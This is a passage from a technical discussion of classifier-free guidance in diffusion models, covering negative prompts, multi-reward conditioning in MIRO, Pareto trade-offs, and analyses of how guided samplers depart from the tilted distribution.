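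The first version of their guidance rule used "lose" labels without a prompt as the negative, so a single strength controlled both prompt and reward. A second version controls them separately by strengthening the prompt with every criterion set to "tie", then adding the difference between the "win" and "lose" predictions, both made with the prompt. Multiplying that difference by 1 gave pictures that beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 74.5% of comparisons, averaged over six measures. Multiplying it by 3 raised this to 79.1%, and by 7.5 to 79.8%. Four of the six measures had also supplied training labels, so part of this gain may reflect biases in those measures.

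### Negative prompts

Users of image generators can choose a negative branch without any model training by typing a description of what they don't want. The program uses this text in place of the empty prompt. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the method as guidance with the sign reversed, since the sampler moves away from pictures that fit the text.

This differs from asking for pictures without the unwanted thing. If p is the chance that a noisy image x will turn into a picture containing glasses, the exact push for "no glasses" is the gradient of log(1 − p), which equals

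−(p / (1 − p)) · ∇ log p

When p is 0.01, the exact push is about one-hundredth as strong as −∇ log p. A negative prompt's push isn't scaled down this way, so it can push hard against glasses even in a picture that was never likely to contain them.

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, found cases in which this backfired. They used Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 sampling steps. In one example, the ordinary prompt produced a person without glasses, but using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps produced a person wearing them. They suggest that subtracting a pattern from a plain background leaves a visible trace of it, just as adding it would, and that the conditional branch then treats the trace as the beginning of an object and keeps drawing it after the negative prompt is removed.

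Negative prompts also take effect late. The two branches receive the same noisy image but share no other information, so the glasses in the negative prompt can't be linked to a location until a face has begun to appear. In another example, the word "glasses" was linked to the face within the first four steps when it was in an ordinary prompt, but only by about the eighth when it was in a negative prompt. Across ten pairs of prompts, the effect of negative nouns peaked around the fifth step, and that of negative adjectives levelled off around the tenth.

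The timing of a negative prompt affects whether it removes an object and how much else in the picture changes. Removing an object took about ten steps of guidance when the negative prompt started at the first step, and about four when it started at the sixth. Starting after the eleventh step no longer removed the object, because its shape was already settled. Ban and colleagues then compared using negative prompts at every step with using them only from step 5 to step 15, with thousands of captions and GPT-4V as the judge. Using them at every step removed the object in about 63% of cases, compared with 54% for the shorter period, but the shorter period kept the rest of the picture closer to the original in 83% of comparisons.

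## Conditioning on several rewards at once

An image generator trained on aesthetic labels alone makes attractive pictures that often don't match the prompt, because the labels don't measure how well an image matches it. One remedy is to label each training example with several rewards and let the user set a target for each. The condition y becomes a reward vector s = (s₁, …, s_N), which lists the N labels. The model learns p(z | s), the distribution of examples that have all N labels.

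### Seven rewards in one image generator

For MIRO, Dufour and colleagues scored 16 million captioned web images with seven models: the LAION aesthetic predictor; the preference models HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward; a CLIP model and VQAScore, which measure how well an image fits its caption; and SciScore, which measures scientific accuracy. They divided each model's scores into bins with equal numbers of images and gave the bin labels to a flow-matching model with 0.36 billion parameters, which they trained for 500,000 steps on images of 256 by 256 pixels.

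By default, guidance steers from an all-low reward vector, s⁻, towards an all-high one, s⁺:

u_w = w · u(x, t, c, s⁺) + (1 − w) · u(x, t, c, s⁻)

Here c is the prompt. Although it appears in both branches, guidance can still improve how well pictures match it, because pictures that don't fit their captions have low CLIP and VQAScore labels, and guidance steers away from such pictures. The models worked best at a guidance scale of 5 to 7, which is a w of 6 to 8 in this notation.

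### Isolating one reward

To strengthen a single reward, the user sets every label in both vectors to its maximum, then lowers that one label to its minimum in the negative vector. If guidance sampled exactly from the tilted distribution, the relevant ratio for reward j would be

p(all high | x) / p(j low, rest high | x) = p(j high | x, rest high) / p(j low | x, rest high)

The chance that the other six rewards are high cancels, leaving the odds of a high label on j among pictures that do well on those six. Dufour and colleagues also adjust the balance between two rewards, A and B. On a scale from 0 to 1, they set the negative label to t for A, 1 − t for B, and 1 for the other five. At t = 0, guidance strengthens only A, and at t = 1 it strengthens only B.

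Almost none of the 16 million images match these negative vectors. Suppose each reward has eight equal-count bins. If the seven rewards were independent, only about 8 images would be in the top bin for all of them. Real rewards are positively correlated. If the ratings were normally distributed and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, about 80,000 images would be in the top bin for all seven rewards, but only about 16 would be in the top bin for six and the bottom bin for a particular seventh. The network has to extrapolate to such images from other combinations of labels, so the direction that isolates one reward is less reliable than the one that contrasts all-high with all-low.

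The same scarcity affects a theoretical claim about diversity. Dufour and colleagues argue that MIRO preserves variety because, as with a single label, mixing its outputs over all reward vectors recovers the training distribution. But most users ask for one vector, usually with every reward set high. For that case, the paper assumes that high-reward pictures are more alike than low-reward ones. It also assumes that every reward vector has some chance of occurring with every caption, which in this example means more than two million vectors per caption.

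### What the labels improved

The team trained models of the same size with no reward labels, with one reward and with all seven. In a second set of runs, they replaced half the web captions with detailed synthetic ones of about 200 tokens. Some of the reward models can't process captions longer than 77 tokens, so the team also generated short captions for the ratings.

| Captions | Reward labels | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
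|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 | 0.212 |
| Real | Aesthetic only | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 | 0.209 |
| Real | ImageReward only | 57 | 5.31 | 1.04 | 0.214 |
| Real | SciScore only | 58 | 4.62 | 0.56 | 0.209 |
| Real | All seven | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 | 0.220 |
| Half synthetic | None | 57 | 4.96 | 0.52 | 0.211 |
| Half synthetic | All seven | 68 | 6.28 | 1.11 | 0.220 |

On real captions, the five-point gain in GenEval doesn't require several rewards. Models trained only on CLIP, VQAScore, PickScore or ImageReward labels also scored 57, and the SciScore model scored 58. The benefit of training on all seven labels is a single model that does well on all the measures at once. MIRO keeps most of the aesthetic-only model's visual appeal without that model's loss on GenEval, and its ImageReward score is slightly higher than that of the model trained on ImageReward alone.

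Reward labels and better captions each raised the GenEval score by 5 points alone, and together they raised it by 16. Adding reward labels to the synthetic captions raised the score for placing objects correctly from 30 to 46 and the score for counting from 44 to 61.

### Testing on rewards the model never saw

MIRO was trained on most of the preference measures in these comparisons and conditioned to maximise them. High scores therefore show that conditioning on the labels works, but not that people would like the pictures more. GenEval is a better test because it uses an object detector that wasn't used for labelling. OpenAI's CLIP model was also held out, but its scores probably resemble those of the CLIP model used for training.

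The paper also includes leave-one-out experiments. For each reward, the team trained a model on the other six, so the missing reward can serve as a held-out measure.

| Reward left out | Its rating with no labels | Its rating when left out | Its rating with all seven | GenEval when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 5.18 | 5.05 | 6.28 | 63 |
| ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 51 |
| PickScore | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 53 |
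| HPSv2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 57 |

For each of the three preference models, about 60% to 75% of the gain remains when the generative model trains without that preference model's label. So most of this improvement isn't specific to one reward model's quirks, though it could still reflect a preference or flaw that the preference models share. None of the aesthetic gain remains when the aesthetic label is left out, so the other six rewards contain little of what the aesthetic predictor measures.

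Leaving out CLIP, SciScore or VQAScore lowered the GenEval score from 57 to 53, 55 and 52, respectively. Small differences in these scores should be treated with caution, because Dufour and colleagues give MIRO's position score as 12.2 in their discussion of the ablations but 19 in their results table.

*How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), by several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with a different architecture and only ImageNet pictures. It reports that MIRO's labels raised GenEval by 5 points and ImageReward from −0.12 to 0.29. The improvement was smaller than in the original experiments and smaller than that from CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another.

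Dufour and colleagues also argue that requiring a balance between rewards prevents reward hacking. The comparison with the aesthetic-only model supports this for one flawed reward. But *Strong Reward Only*, which studies image generators fine-tuned to maximise several rewards, finds that using more than one doesn't inherently prevent reward hacking and that success depends on how reliable the reward models are. Conditioning pushes less hard on the rewards than maximisation does, but it can't correct an error that all seven reward models share.

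### Why the maximum of everything is not the best request

The team varied the aesthetic target of the model with synthetic captions and set the other six reward targets to their maximum. The negative vector stayed the same.

| Aesthetic target | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 6.28 | 1.11 |
| 0.625 | 75 | 5.24 | 1.18 |

Lowering the aesthetic target made the pictures match their prompts better but gave up most of the gain in visual appeal. Both held-out measures peaked below the maximum target, GenEval at 0.625 and OpenAI's CLIP score at 0.375. HPSv2 and PickScore kept rising with the target, so a developer who looked only at those two would have chosen the maximum. Leaving the aesthetic label out of training had a similar effect, raising GenEval from 57 to 63 on real captions.

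The team found the value of 0.625 by trying different targets on GenEval, so the score of 75 may be slightly too high, but this tuning is unlikely to explain a gain as large as seven points. A fairer comparison would use one set of prompts to choose the target and another to measure the result.

Visual appeal and caption match probably conflict in web data, which leaves few training examples of the all-high vector that users request by default. This may explain part of the effect. Strong guidance may add to the problem by favouring pictures that do much better on one reward than another. Suppose two pictures are equally common in the data, and two independent rewards each label a picture "high" or "low".

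| Picture | Chance of "high" on reward 1 | Chance of "high" on reward 2 | Chance of both "high" | Odds of both "high" against both "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 81 |
| Lopsided | 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 250 |

Plain conditioning on "high" for both rewards makes the balanced picture four times as common as the lopsided one. Guidance multiplies each picture's frequency by its odds raised to the power w − 1. In the tilted distribution, the lopsided picture overtakes the balanced one by w = 3 and is about 650 times as common at w = 8, because near-certainty on one reward makes up for failure on the other.

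Dufour and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same formula. They argue that it strongly favours pictures that do well on every reward, because the logarithm of the joint odds is a sum over the rewards when the rewards are independent. But one very large term in a sum can outweigh several low ones. Conditioning on the all-high vector protects against pictures that do very well on one reward and poorly on others, and this conditioning matters relatively less as guidance gets stronger.

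### When the rewards overlap

Splitting the odds into a separate term for each reward requires the rewards to be conditionally independent, meaning that once the noisy picture and prompt are known, one rating gives no information about another. This holds for a finished picture, because each reward model's rating of it is fixed. But a noisy picture could still turn into many different finished ones, and those that score high on HPSv2 will usually score high on PickScore too.

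Suppose a noisy picture has an 80% chance of a "high" label on each of two rewards. If the labels are independent, the odds of two "high" labels against two "low" ones are 4 · 4 = 16 to 1. If the two rewards always agree, the odds are 4 to 1. With seven rewards, the odds are 16,384 to 1 if the labels are independent and still 4 to 1 if they always agree. MIRO's network learns from the joint labels, so in principle its guidance follows the correct odds, and adding a copy of an existing reward changes nothing. In a weighted sum of rewards, a copy would double that reward's influence.

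Dufour and colleagues prove, for one statistical model of the ratings, that correlation has no effect if the top and bottom labels are equally extreme. They suggest that MIRO's bins approximately meet this condition. But the proof requires the labels to be equally extreme for each noisy picture, and equal-count bins are balanced only over the whole data set. In the example, the condition fails because "high" is four times as likely as "low".

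The paper also gives a formula for the effective number of rewards, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the ratings' covariance matrix, or the variances of the ratings along uncorrelated directions. For seven rewards with equal variance and correlations of 0.5, the effective number is 2.8. Adding a reward that measures something new is therefore more useful than adding a fourth model of human preference.

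### Training speed and cost

The paper reports that MIRO reached the unlabelled model's final aesthetic rating in one-nineteenth of the training steps. The speed-up was 6.2-fold for HPSv2, 3.5-fold for PickScore and 3.3-fold for ImageReward. All four ratings were training labels, so users can request high ratings from MIRO but not from the unlabelled model. Part of the speed-up therefore comes from requesting the best of what the network has learned, rather than from faster learning. Some sample pictures suggest that drawing improved too. For a prompt about a tiger in a tuxedo, MIRO produced a good layout and an appealing tiger by 50,000 steps, while the unlabelled model took 200,000.

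Counting steps also leaves out the GPU time needed to label the images. According to the model card by Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, *MIRO (main)*, training took about 52 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, or 830 GPU-hours. If both models take the same GPU time per step, matching the unlabelled model's aesthetic rating would take about 44 GPU-hours of training plus the 369 GPU-hours spent on rating the images. That is half of the full training time, compared with one-nineteenth when only steps are counted. Matching its ImageReward score would save about a quarter of the time. Developers can reuse the labels in later runs, and dropping VQAScore would cut the rating time to 131 GPU-hours, though GenEval fell by 5 points without it.

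Reward labels can be added late in training. A model trained without them for 450,000 steps and with them for the last 50,000 reached an aesthetic rating of 6.22 and a GenEval score of 56, almost the same as full MIRO training, although its ImageReward was lower (0.88 against 1.06). A developer with an existing image generator could therefore get much of the benefit from a short period of further training with reward labels.

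Dufour and colleagues got their results from partly filtered data, although they argue that labels make discarding data unnecessary. They explain in their code documentation that they used only LAION images with an aesthetic rating of at least 6, because the full set was about ten times larger and the less attractive images added little.

MIRO scored 68 on GenEval, and FLUX-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters, scored 67. MIRO needed 4.16 trillion operations per image, while FLUX-dev needed 1,540 trillion, about 370 times as many. These figures measure the computation needed to generate an image, although the MIRO paper presents them as evidence of "exceptional training efficiency". FLUX-dev also produces much larger images than MIRO's 256 by 256 pixels, so the operation counts aren't directly comparable.

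### Selecting the best of many samples

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The program generates N images for a prompt, rates them and keeps the highest-rated one. It requires no labels or retraining, but the compute it needs grows in proportion to N.

Dufour and colleagues compared the two approaches, with N up to 128:

| Reward used to select and rate | MIRO images needed to match the unlabelled model's best of 128 |
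|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 1 (exceeds it) |
| HPSv2 | 1 (exceeds it) |
| PickScore | 4 |
| ImageReward | 8 |

Plain conditioning wouldn't normally produce so large an advantage. If ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 128 samples averages 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The top bin of eight equal-count bins averages 1.65, about the same as the best of 12 or 13 samples. But MIRO also uses strong guidance, and its bins cover the whole data set. For a prompt that usually gives dull pictures, the top aesthetic label may therefore correspond to a much higher score than the best of 128 attempts would reach.

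The two methods can also work together. Choosing the best of 128 MIRO images by ImageReward raised that rating from 1.11 to 1.61 and GenEval from 68 to 75, with no change in the aesthetic rating. Choosing by aesthetic rating raised that rating to 6.81 but lowered GenEval to 63. Dufour and colleagues point out that setting the aesthetic target to 0.625 also gives a GenEval score of 75, with one image instead of 128. However, the aesthetic rating then falls to 5.24 and ImageReward reaches only 1.18. Because selection rates finished images, it can reject a failure that guidance didn't prevent.

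### Choosing a point on the trade-off

When rewards conflict, no single output is best on all of them. The Pareto front is the set of outputs that can't be improved on one reward without getting worse on another. A user of a reward-conditioned model has to request a combination of rewards near this front. Requesting rewards far below it leads to worse outputs than necessary, while there may be no output with rewards far above it.

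Shrestha, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-Objective Optimization*, automate this choice for design problems, such as proteins and engineering parts, where testing a new design is expensive. They train a diffusion model on past designs and their measured results, then sample with classifier-free guidance. The method has three parts:

1. During training, it divides the space of results into a grid. It gives more weight to cells that contain many designs and to cells whose designs few others beat on every objective. The first rule limits the influence of rare results that the network can't learn well.
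2. To choose targets, it picks good designs spread across different trade-offs and moves their results a little further in the direction of improvement.
3. It adds random noise to these targets so that they don't bunch together, and generates one design for each.

The second part relies on extrapolation, which carries the same risks as it does with a single reward. Shrestha and colleagues report results that are competitive with the best earlier methods and more consistent across tasks, on a benchmark that included test functions, robot control, engineering and molecule design.

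Another approach lets the user specify how much each reward matters instead of how high it should be. Developers who fine-tune a generator by reinforcement learning usually add the rewards together with fixed weights, which commits the model to one trade-off. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) objects to this because preferences vary between users and between prompts. It mixes the denoising processes of models trained on separate rewards, so the computation it needs grows with the number of rewards.

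*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes the reward weights as an input. For each prompt, the method draws random weights that add up to one, and the model generates a group of images with those weights. The method scores the images on every reward and rescales each reward by its average and spread within the group, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate. It then computes a separate loss for each reward and adds the losses, each multiplied by its weight. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. After training, the user can move a slider to set the balance between, for example, preserving a photograph and following an instruction to edit it. In tests on image generation, image editing and video, the single model matched or beat models trained separately for fixed weights.

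Weights and targets let a user request different outputs. Suppose three outputs have rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third is on the Pareto front, but no weights make it the best choice, because its weighted sum is always 0.4 and one of the others always reaches at least 0.5. A reward-conditioned model can produce it when conditioned on (0.4, 0.4). However, a user can also set a target that no output meets, such as (1, 1), whereas every choice of weights has at least one best output.

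## Which distribution guided sampling produces

Guided sampling generally does not produce the tilted distribution, even with exact conditional and unconditional scores and vanishingly small steps. At each noise level, the guided score is the correct score for a tilted density. But these densities don't come from a single noising process, so a sampler that moves from one level to the next ends up with a different distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that theorists knew of this flaw, but that it was ignored in practice and in much of the literature.

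### Tilting before or after adding noise

A diffusion sampler works because its scores all describe the same data at different noise levels. To sample from the tilted distribution, it would need the scores of tilted data to which noise had been added. Guidance reverses the order and tilts data that are already noisy. Up to constants, the two densities are

tilt, then add noise: pₜ(x) · E[p(y | z)ʷ | xₜ = x]

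add noise, then tilt: pₜ(x) · (E[p(y | z) | xₜ = x])ʷ

where the averages run over the clean examples z that could have led to the noisy x. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, derive this difference. The first density averages the powers, and the second takes the power of the average. They agree at w = 0, at w = 1 and when no noise is left.

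For example, suppose that w is 2 and that a noisy picture is equally likely to become an output with a 90% chance of a "high" label or one with a 10% chance. The average of the squares is 0.41, but the square of the average is 0.25. For a second noisy picture, which is certain to become an output with a 50% chance, both quantities are 0.25. Exact tilting would therefore favour the first picture by a factor of 1.64, while guidance gives the two equal weight, and so gives too little weight to noisy pictures whose outcome is still uncertain. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports a related effect in classifier guidance, where larger scales bend the sampling paths further away from the region where the classifier is uncertain.

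The problem also affects guidance by other kinds of score. *REPA-G* (2026) steers an image generator towards the visual features of a chosen picture, but its gradient rule would sample from the intended tilted distribution only under two extra assumptions.

### A Gaussian example with exact answers

Bradley and Nakkiran found a case in which they could fully calculate the distribution that guided sampling produces. Each label is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and each example is its label plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The unconditional distribution therefore has variance 2, while the conditional distribution for the label 0 has variance 1. Both have mean 0, so guidance can change only the spread.

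The tilted density is proportional to exp(−w·x²/2) · exp(−(1 − w)·x²/4), which is a Gaussian with variance 2/(w + 1).

For the sampler, let v be the variance of the noise added to the data. The noisy conditional distribution has variance 1 + v and the noisy unconditional one has 2 + v. The score of a Gaussian with mean 0 is −x divided by its variance, so the guided score is

−x · [w / (1 + v) + (1 − w) / (2 + v)]

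As v falls, the deterministic sampler multiplies all samples by the same factor, so they remain Gaussian. Their variance is (1 + v)ʷ · (2 + v)^(1 − w), which reaches 2^(1 − w) when v = 0. The random sampler also adds noise at each step, and its final variance is (2 − 2^(2 − 2w)) / (2w − 1).

| w | Tilted distribution | Random sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
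| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Both samplers produce less variety than the tilt. At large w, the random sampler's variance approaches half that of the tilt, while the deterministic sampler's variance halves each time w increases by 1. The two samplers are equivalent without guidance, but with guidance the choice of sampler changes the result a good deal.

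The mismatch already appears partway through sampling. At w = 3 and v = 1, the guided score belongs to a Gaussian with variance 1.2, while the tilted data with noise added would have variance 1.5. The deterministic sampler's points have variance 0.89 at this stage and the random sampler's have 1.04, so neither set of points matches the Gaussian whose score the sampler follows.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact expression for the deterministic sampler's output that holds far beyond Gaussians. With noise measured by its variance v, the output density is proportional to

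p₊(x)ʷ · p₋(x)^(1 − w) · exp(−½ · w · (w − 1) · ∫ ‖s₊ − s₋‖² dv)

The first two factors are the tilt, and the third is a correction that accumulates along the path leading to x. Here s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the conditional and negative branches. For w above 1, the correction makes an output rarer if the branches disagreed strongly along its path. In the Gaussian example at w = 3, the tilt and the correction are both proportional to exp(−x²), so the variance is 0.25 instead of the 0.5 that the tilt alone would give. For images, nobody can evaluate the formula without following every path, but in a toy problem with known scores, Jiang and Ma's samples closely matched the formula.

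The correction has no effect if the two scores differ by the same amount everywhere. Suppose "high" examples follow a bell curve around 1 and "low" examples one around −1, both with variance 1. Steering away from "low" at w = 2 then samples exactly from the tilted distribution, which is a bell curve around 3. Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that samples stay near the data.

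### Guidance as a predictor and a corrector

Bradley and Nakkiran also showed what the random sampler does at each step. They split the guided score into two parts:

w · s(x, t, y) + (1 − w) · s(x, t, ∅) = ½ · s(x, t, y) + ½ · [(2w − 1) · s(x, t, y) + (2 − 2w) · s(x, t, ∅)]

The random sampler pushes along the score twice as hard as the deterministic one. Half of its push therefore removes a little noise through an ordinary deterministic step for the plain conditional distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran call this part the predictor. The other half, together with the fresh noise, is one step of Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts along a score. Such a walk settles into the distribution whose score it follows if it is repeated many times at a fixed noise level. This part is the corrector, and its target is the noisy tilted density with strength 2w − 1 instead of w.

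At w = 3, for instance, the corrector's target is the tilt at strength 5. In the Gaussian example, this tilt has variance 0.33, while the plain conditional distribution has variance 1. The sampler ends close to the target, at 0.39, but doesn't reach it because it takes only one corrective step before the noise level changes.

The equivalence is exact only as the step size approaches zero. As a check, Bradley and Nakkiran generated pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, once with 200 steps of ordinary guided sampling and once with 100 pairs of predictor and corrector steps. Guidance looked similarly strong in both sets. Taking more corrector steps per noise level tended to improve image quality, while raising the guidance strength tended to improve the match with the prompt. With enough corrector steps, some pictures were good without any guidance.

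This account doesn't cover the deterministic sampler, which is the more common choice. It is also unclear why the two samplers often give similar images in practice when they differ so much in the Gaussian example. Overlap between classes may partly explain this. In a test with three clusters, Bradley and Nakkiran found that the samplers' outputs became more alike when the clusters were wider.

### Drift away from the other class

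When each clean example clearly belongs to one class, the classifier assigns probability 1 to every example in that class, so the tilted distribution is the same for every positive w. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, studied this case with two classes on separate intervals, such as [1, 2] and [−2, −1]. They proved that when the deterministic sampler is guided toward the class on [1, 2], its samples still concentrate near 2, the edge farthest from the other class, as w grows.

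The sample reaches the far edge of the correct interval in two phases. Guidance adds a push proportional to w − 1 and to the probability that the noisy sample belongs to the wrong class. Early on, this probability is substantial, and the push carries the sample through the correct interval and out the other side. Once the sample is far enough out, the probability is tiny and the push disappears. The ordinary conditional score then pulls the sample back, but the sample reaches the far edge too late to move much further in.

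The theorem gives a useful bound only when the logarithm of w exceeds about 1,000, so the evidence for ordinary strengths comes from experiments. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated two square classes side by side and found the same drift at ordinary strengths. When w was large, the samples overshot and returned. The best results came at w = 4, where the samples were tightly concentrated but mostly still inside the class. They also tested the MNIST handwritten digits, with 0 as one class and all other digits as the other. The paths again overshot and returned at high strengths, and the best-looking digits again came at w = 4.

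On ImageNet, where classes are much harder to separate, the overshoot and return did not appear even at w = 25. The samples instead kept moving in the direction that separates the chosen class from the others. This resembles a second case that Chidambaram and colleagues analysed, with two overlapping bell curves around 1 and −1, both of variance 1. There the samples move outwards without limit as w grows. For this case, the deterministic sampler follows

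dx/ds = w − (w − 1) · tanh(s·x)

where s runs from 0 to 1 and x starts as a standard bell-curve number. At w = 4, the median sample ends at about 2.3. The tilted distribution has a median of 1.5 and the plain conditional distribution has a median of 1, so most of the shift comes from the sampler's failure to hit the tilt.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with two overlapping clusters in a plane. At w = 5, the guided samples formed clouds that were too narrow, and some lay where the original data were rare. The mean of the tilted distribution moved only slightly. When the guided samples and the tilted distribution matched the label about equally well, the tilted distribution stayed closer to the original data.

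### Errors in the learned score

Overshooting matters more when the networks are inexact. Networks are trained on noisy versions of real examples, which almost never lie far out in the tails. A network can therefore be badly wrong there while its training loss barely increases, and strong guidance moves samples through those regions.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that, for any level of average error, a pair of learned scores can stay within that level and still make guidance fail when its strength w is large enough. The scores they construct are exact up to a distant point and wrong beyond it in a way that stops a sample from moving once it passes that point. Nearly every sample then ends outside the data. The construction requires enormous values of w, and it doesn't show that every small error has this effect. But in their simulations with the square classes, some paths did fail to return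 at large w, because of errors in the estimated scores or in the numerical solution.

In their ImageNet test, they measured how far the generated pixel values strayed outside the valid range. The largest guidance strength that kept the values in range, w = 5, seemed to give the best pictures, and higher strengths added visual oddities. They suggest choosing the strength this way as a possible rule of thumb, but they tested it on only a few classes.

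Guidance can also reduce the effect of network errors. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network on a distribution with one dominant cluster and several minor ones. The learned score was accurate near the dominant cluster and poor elsewhere, so plain conditional sampling produced too many points in unlikely places. At w = 3, samples from the exact and learned scores nearly agreed, but both concentrated around the dominant cluster and underrepresented the minor ones. The effect of guidance on errors thus depends on whether it moves samples towards or away from regions the network has learned well.

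### Exaggerated features and the zero-noise sample

In the examples so far, the unconditional distribution contains everything in the conditional one. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that real image models differ because the unconditional branch is less detailed than the conditional one. They model the conditional distribution as several Gaussian clusters whose centres μₖ are equally far from a common point μ̄, and the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian centred at μ̄ with the same spread as each cluster.

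They solve the deterministic sampler for this model at every strength. Its output density is

W(x) · Σₖ πₖ · N(x; μ̄ + w·(μₖ − μ̄), w·Σ)

where πₖ is the share of cluster k, Σ is the clusters' covariance and N is the Gaussian density. The sum describes the original clusters moved w times as far from μ̄, each with w times its original variance. This is feature magnification, since whatever distinguishes a cluster from the average becomes w times as pronounced.

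The factor W(x) arises because the guided velocity would produce those enlarged clusters only if the starting noise were also w times as variable. The sampler starts from ordinary noise, so large starting values are too rare to produce the enlarged clusters. Outputs from small starting values are therefore more common, and W is highest at the output the sampler would produce from a starting value of zero.

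In one example, two conditional clusters of variance 1 are centred at −3 and 3, and the unconditional distribution is a Gaussian of variance 1 centred at 0. At w = 3, the enlarged clusters are centred at −9 and 9 and have a variance of 3. W then shifts them inwards. In the right-hand cluster, points one standard deviation inside the centre become about seven times as common as points one standard deviation outside it, and the median sample ends at 8.1. The tilted distribution also has clusters at −9 and 9, but their variance is only 1. In this model, therefore, most of the exaggeration is already present in the tilt, and the sampler's clusters are wider than the tilted distribution's.

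Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the concentration around the zero-noise sample is limited. However large w becomes, W falls off no faster than a Gaussian with the clusters' original spread. In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example, by contrast, the variance shrinks towards zero as w grows. The results differ because Bradley and Nakkiran's unconditional distribution is wider than the conditional one, while Pfrommer and colleagues give the unconditional distribution and each cluster the same spread. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect real unconditional distributions to be much wider, so real models may lose more variety than their bound suggests.

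They tested the predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2 Klein and their own ImageNet models, with 10,000 images per prompt or class at each guidance strength. They sorted the images into clusters, which moved away from the unconditional average as the strength increased, with no net movement in random directions. This is a weak test, because they defined the direction by where each cluster had ended up at w = 12. The clusters also became lopsided towards the centre as guidance increased, as the factor W predicts, and this is better evidence.

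Pfrommer and colleagues also tested prompts that produce two kinds of picture about equally often, such as an animal facing left or right. Starting from zero noise gave pictures full of artefacts, so they removed only the coarse patterns, which set a picture's layout, from the starting noise. As w rose, more of the ordinary samples showed the same version as these pictures, but the other version still appeared at w = 12. Their main chart shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so the typical effect is smaller than the chart suggests.

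### What guidance improves for general data

Each of these results depends on a particular family of distributions. Jiao and colleagues prove a weaker result for a broad class of data. They show that, with the random sampler, guidance lowers the average of 1 / p(y | z), where p(y | z) is the probability that an output z would get the requested label y.

This average depends heavily on the outputs least likely to get the label. An output with a 90% chance of "high" counts as 1.1, and one with a 10% chance counts as 10. In the three-output example, plain conditioning gives an average of 2.6, and A accounts for half of it despite making up only 13% of the samples. On the tilted distribution at w = 2, the average would be 1.6. The theorem supports the view that guidance works mainly by removing outputs that are unlikely to get the label. It doesn't establish that the average chance of the label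 rises, or that the outputs remain varied or realistic.

### Yes-or-no reward labels

This kind of improvement isn't possible with many reward labels. If a reward model always gives the same output the same label, the reciprocal is already 1, its lowest possible value, for every output labeled "high". The guidance strength should then in theory make no difference, as with the two separate classes.

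The correct score is therefore the conditional score at every positive strength, but guidance still multiplies the label's contribution to the score by w while the example is noisy. With exact networks, the entire effect of raising w above 1 comes from tilting the distribution after adding noise instead of before.

This error can be useful. Suppose each example is a number measuring its quality, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the reward model labels the better half "high". The median quality of the "high" examples is 0.67, and the tilted distribution has the same median at every positive w. But the deterministic sampler at w = 3 gives a median of about 1.4, which only 8% of the data exceed. Guidance has acted like a much stricter threshold, even though the labels don't distinguish among the "high" examples.

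Moving away from the "low" examples works well here because it is the same as moving towards higher quality. In pictures, many features separate "high" from "low", including photographers' signatures and bright colours, and this movement can exaggerate those as readily as it improves composition.

In some theorems, guidance exactly multiplies a density by a power of the label's probability. MIRO's odds formula is one example, and CFGRL, which uses guidance to improve robot policies, conditions on a yes-or-no label of this kind. These results are correct for a single noise level, but they don't determine the distribution of finished samples either.

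If the negative branch is conditioned on low reward and each picture always gets the same label, no tilted distribution exists. No finished picture can have both labels, so the ratio of its probability under "high" to its probability under "low" has a zero denominator for every "high" picture. The ratio is defined only while noise remains, so the outcome depends entirely on the path the sampler takes. Labels from human raters who sometimes disagree avoid this problem, provided every picture has some chance of each label. The tilted distribution then exists and changes with w, but the sampler still drifts away from it.

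## How guidance strength trades against quality and diversity

Researchers usually choose a guidance strength by generating thousands of images at each of several values of w and computing the same measures for each value. The best value depends on the measure, because each measure reflects a different mixture of adherence, variety and visual quality.

### What the measures capture and miss

FID passes real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and treats the internal features of each set as a Gaussian. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂,

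FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Broken images and missing variety both raise FID, so the number alone can't show which of them is to blame. It also ignores the prompt.

The Inception Score uses the same classifier but no real images. It is

exp(E[KL(p(class | image) ‖ p(class))])

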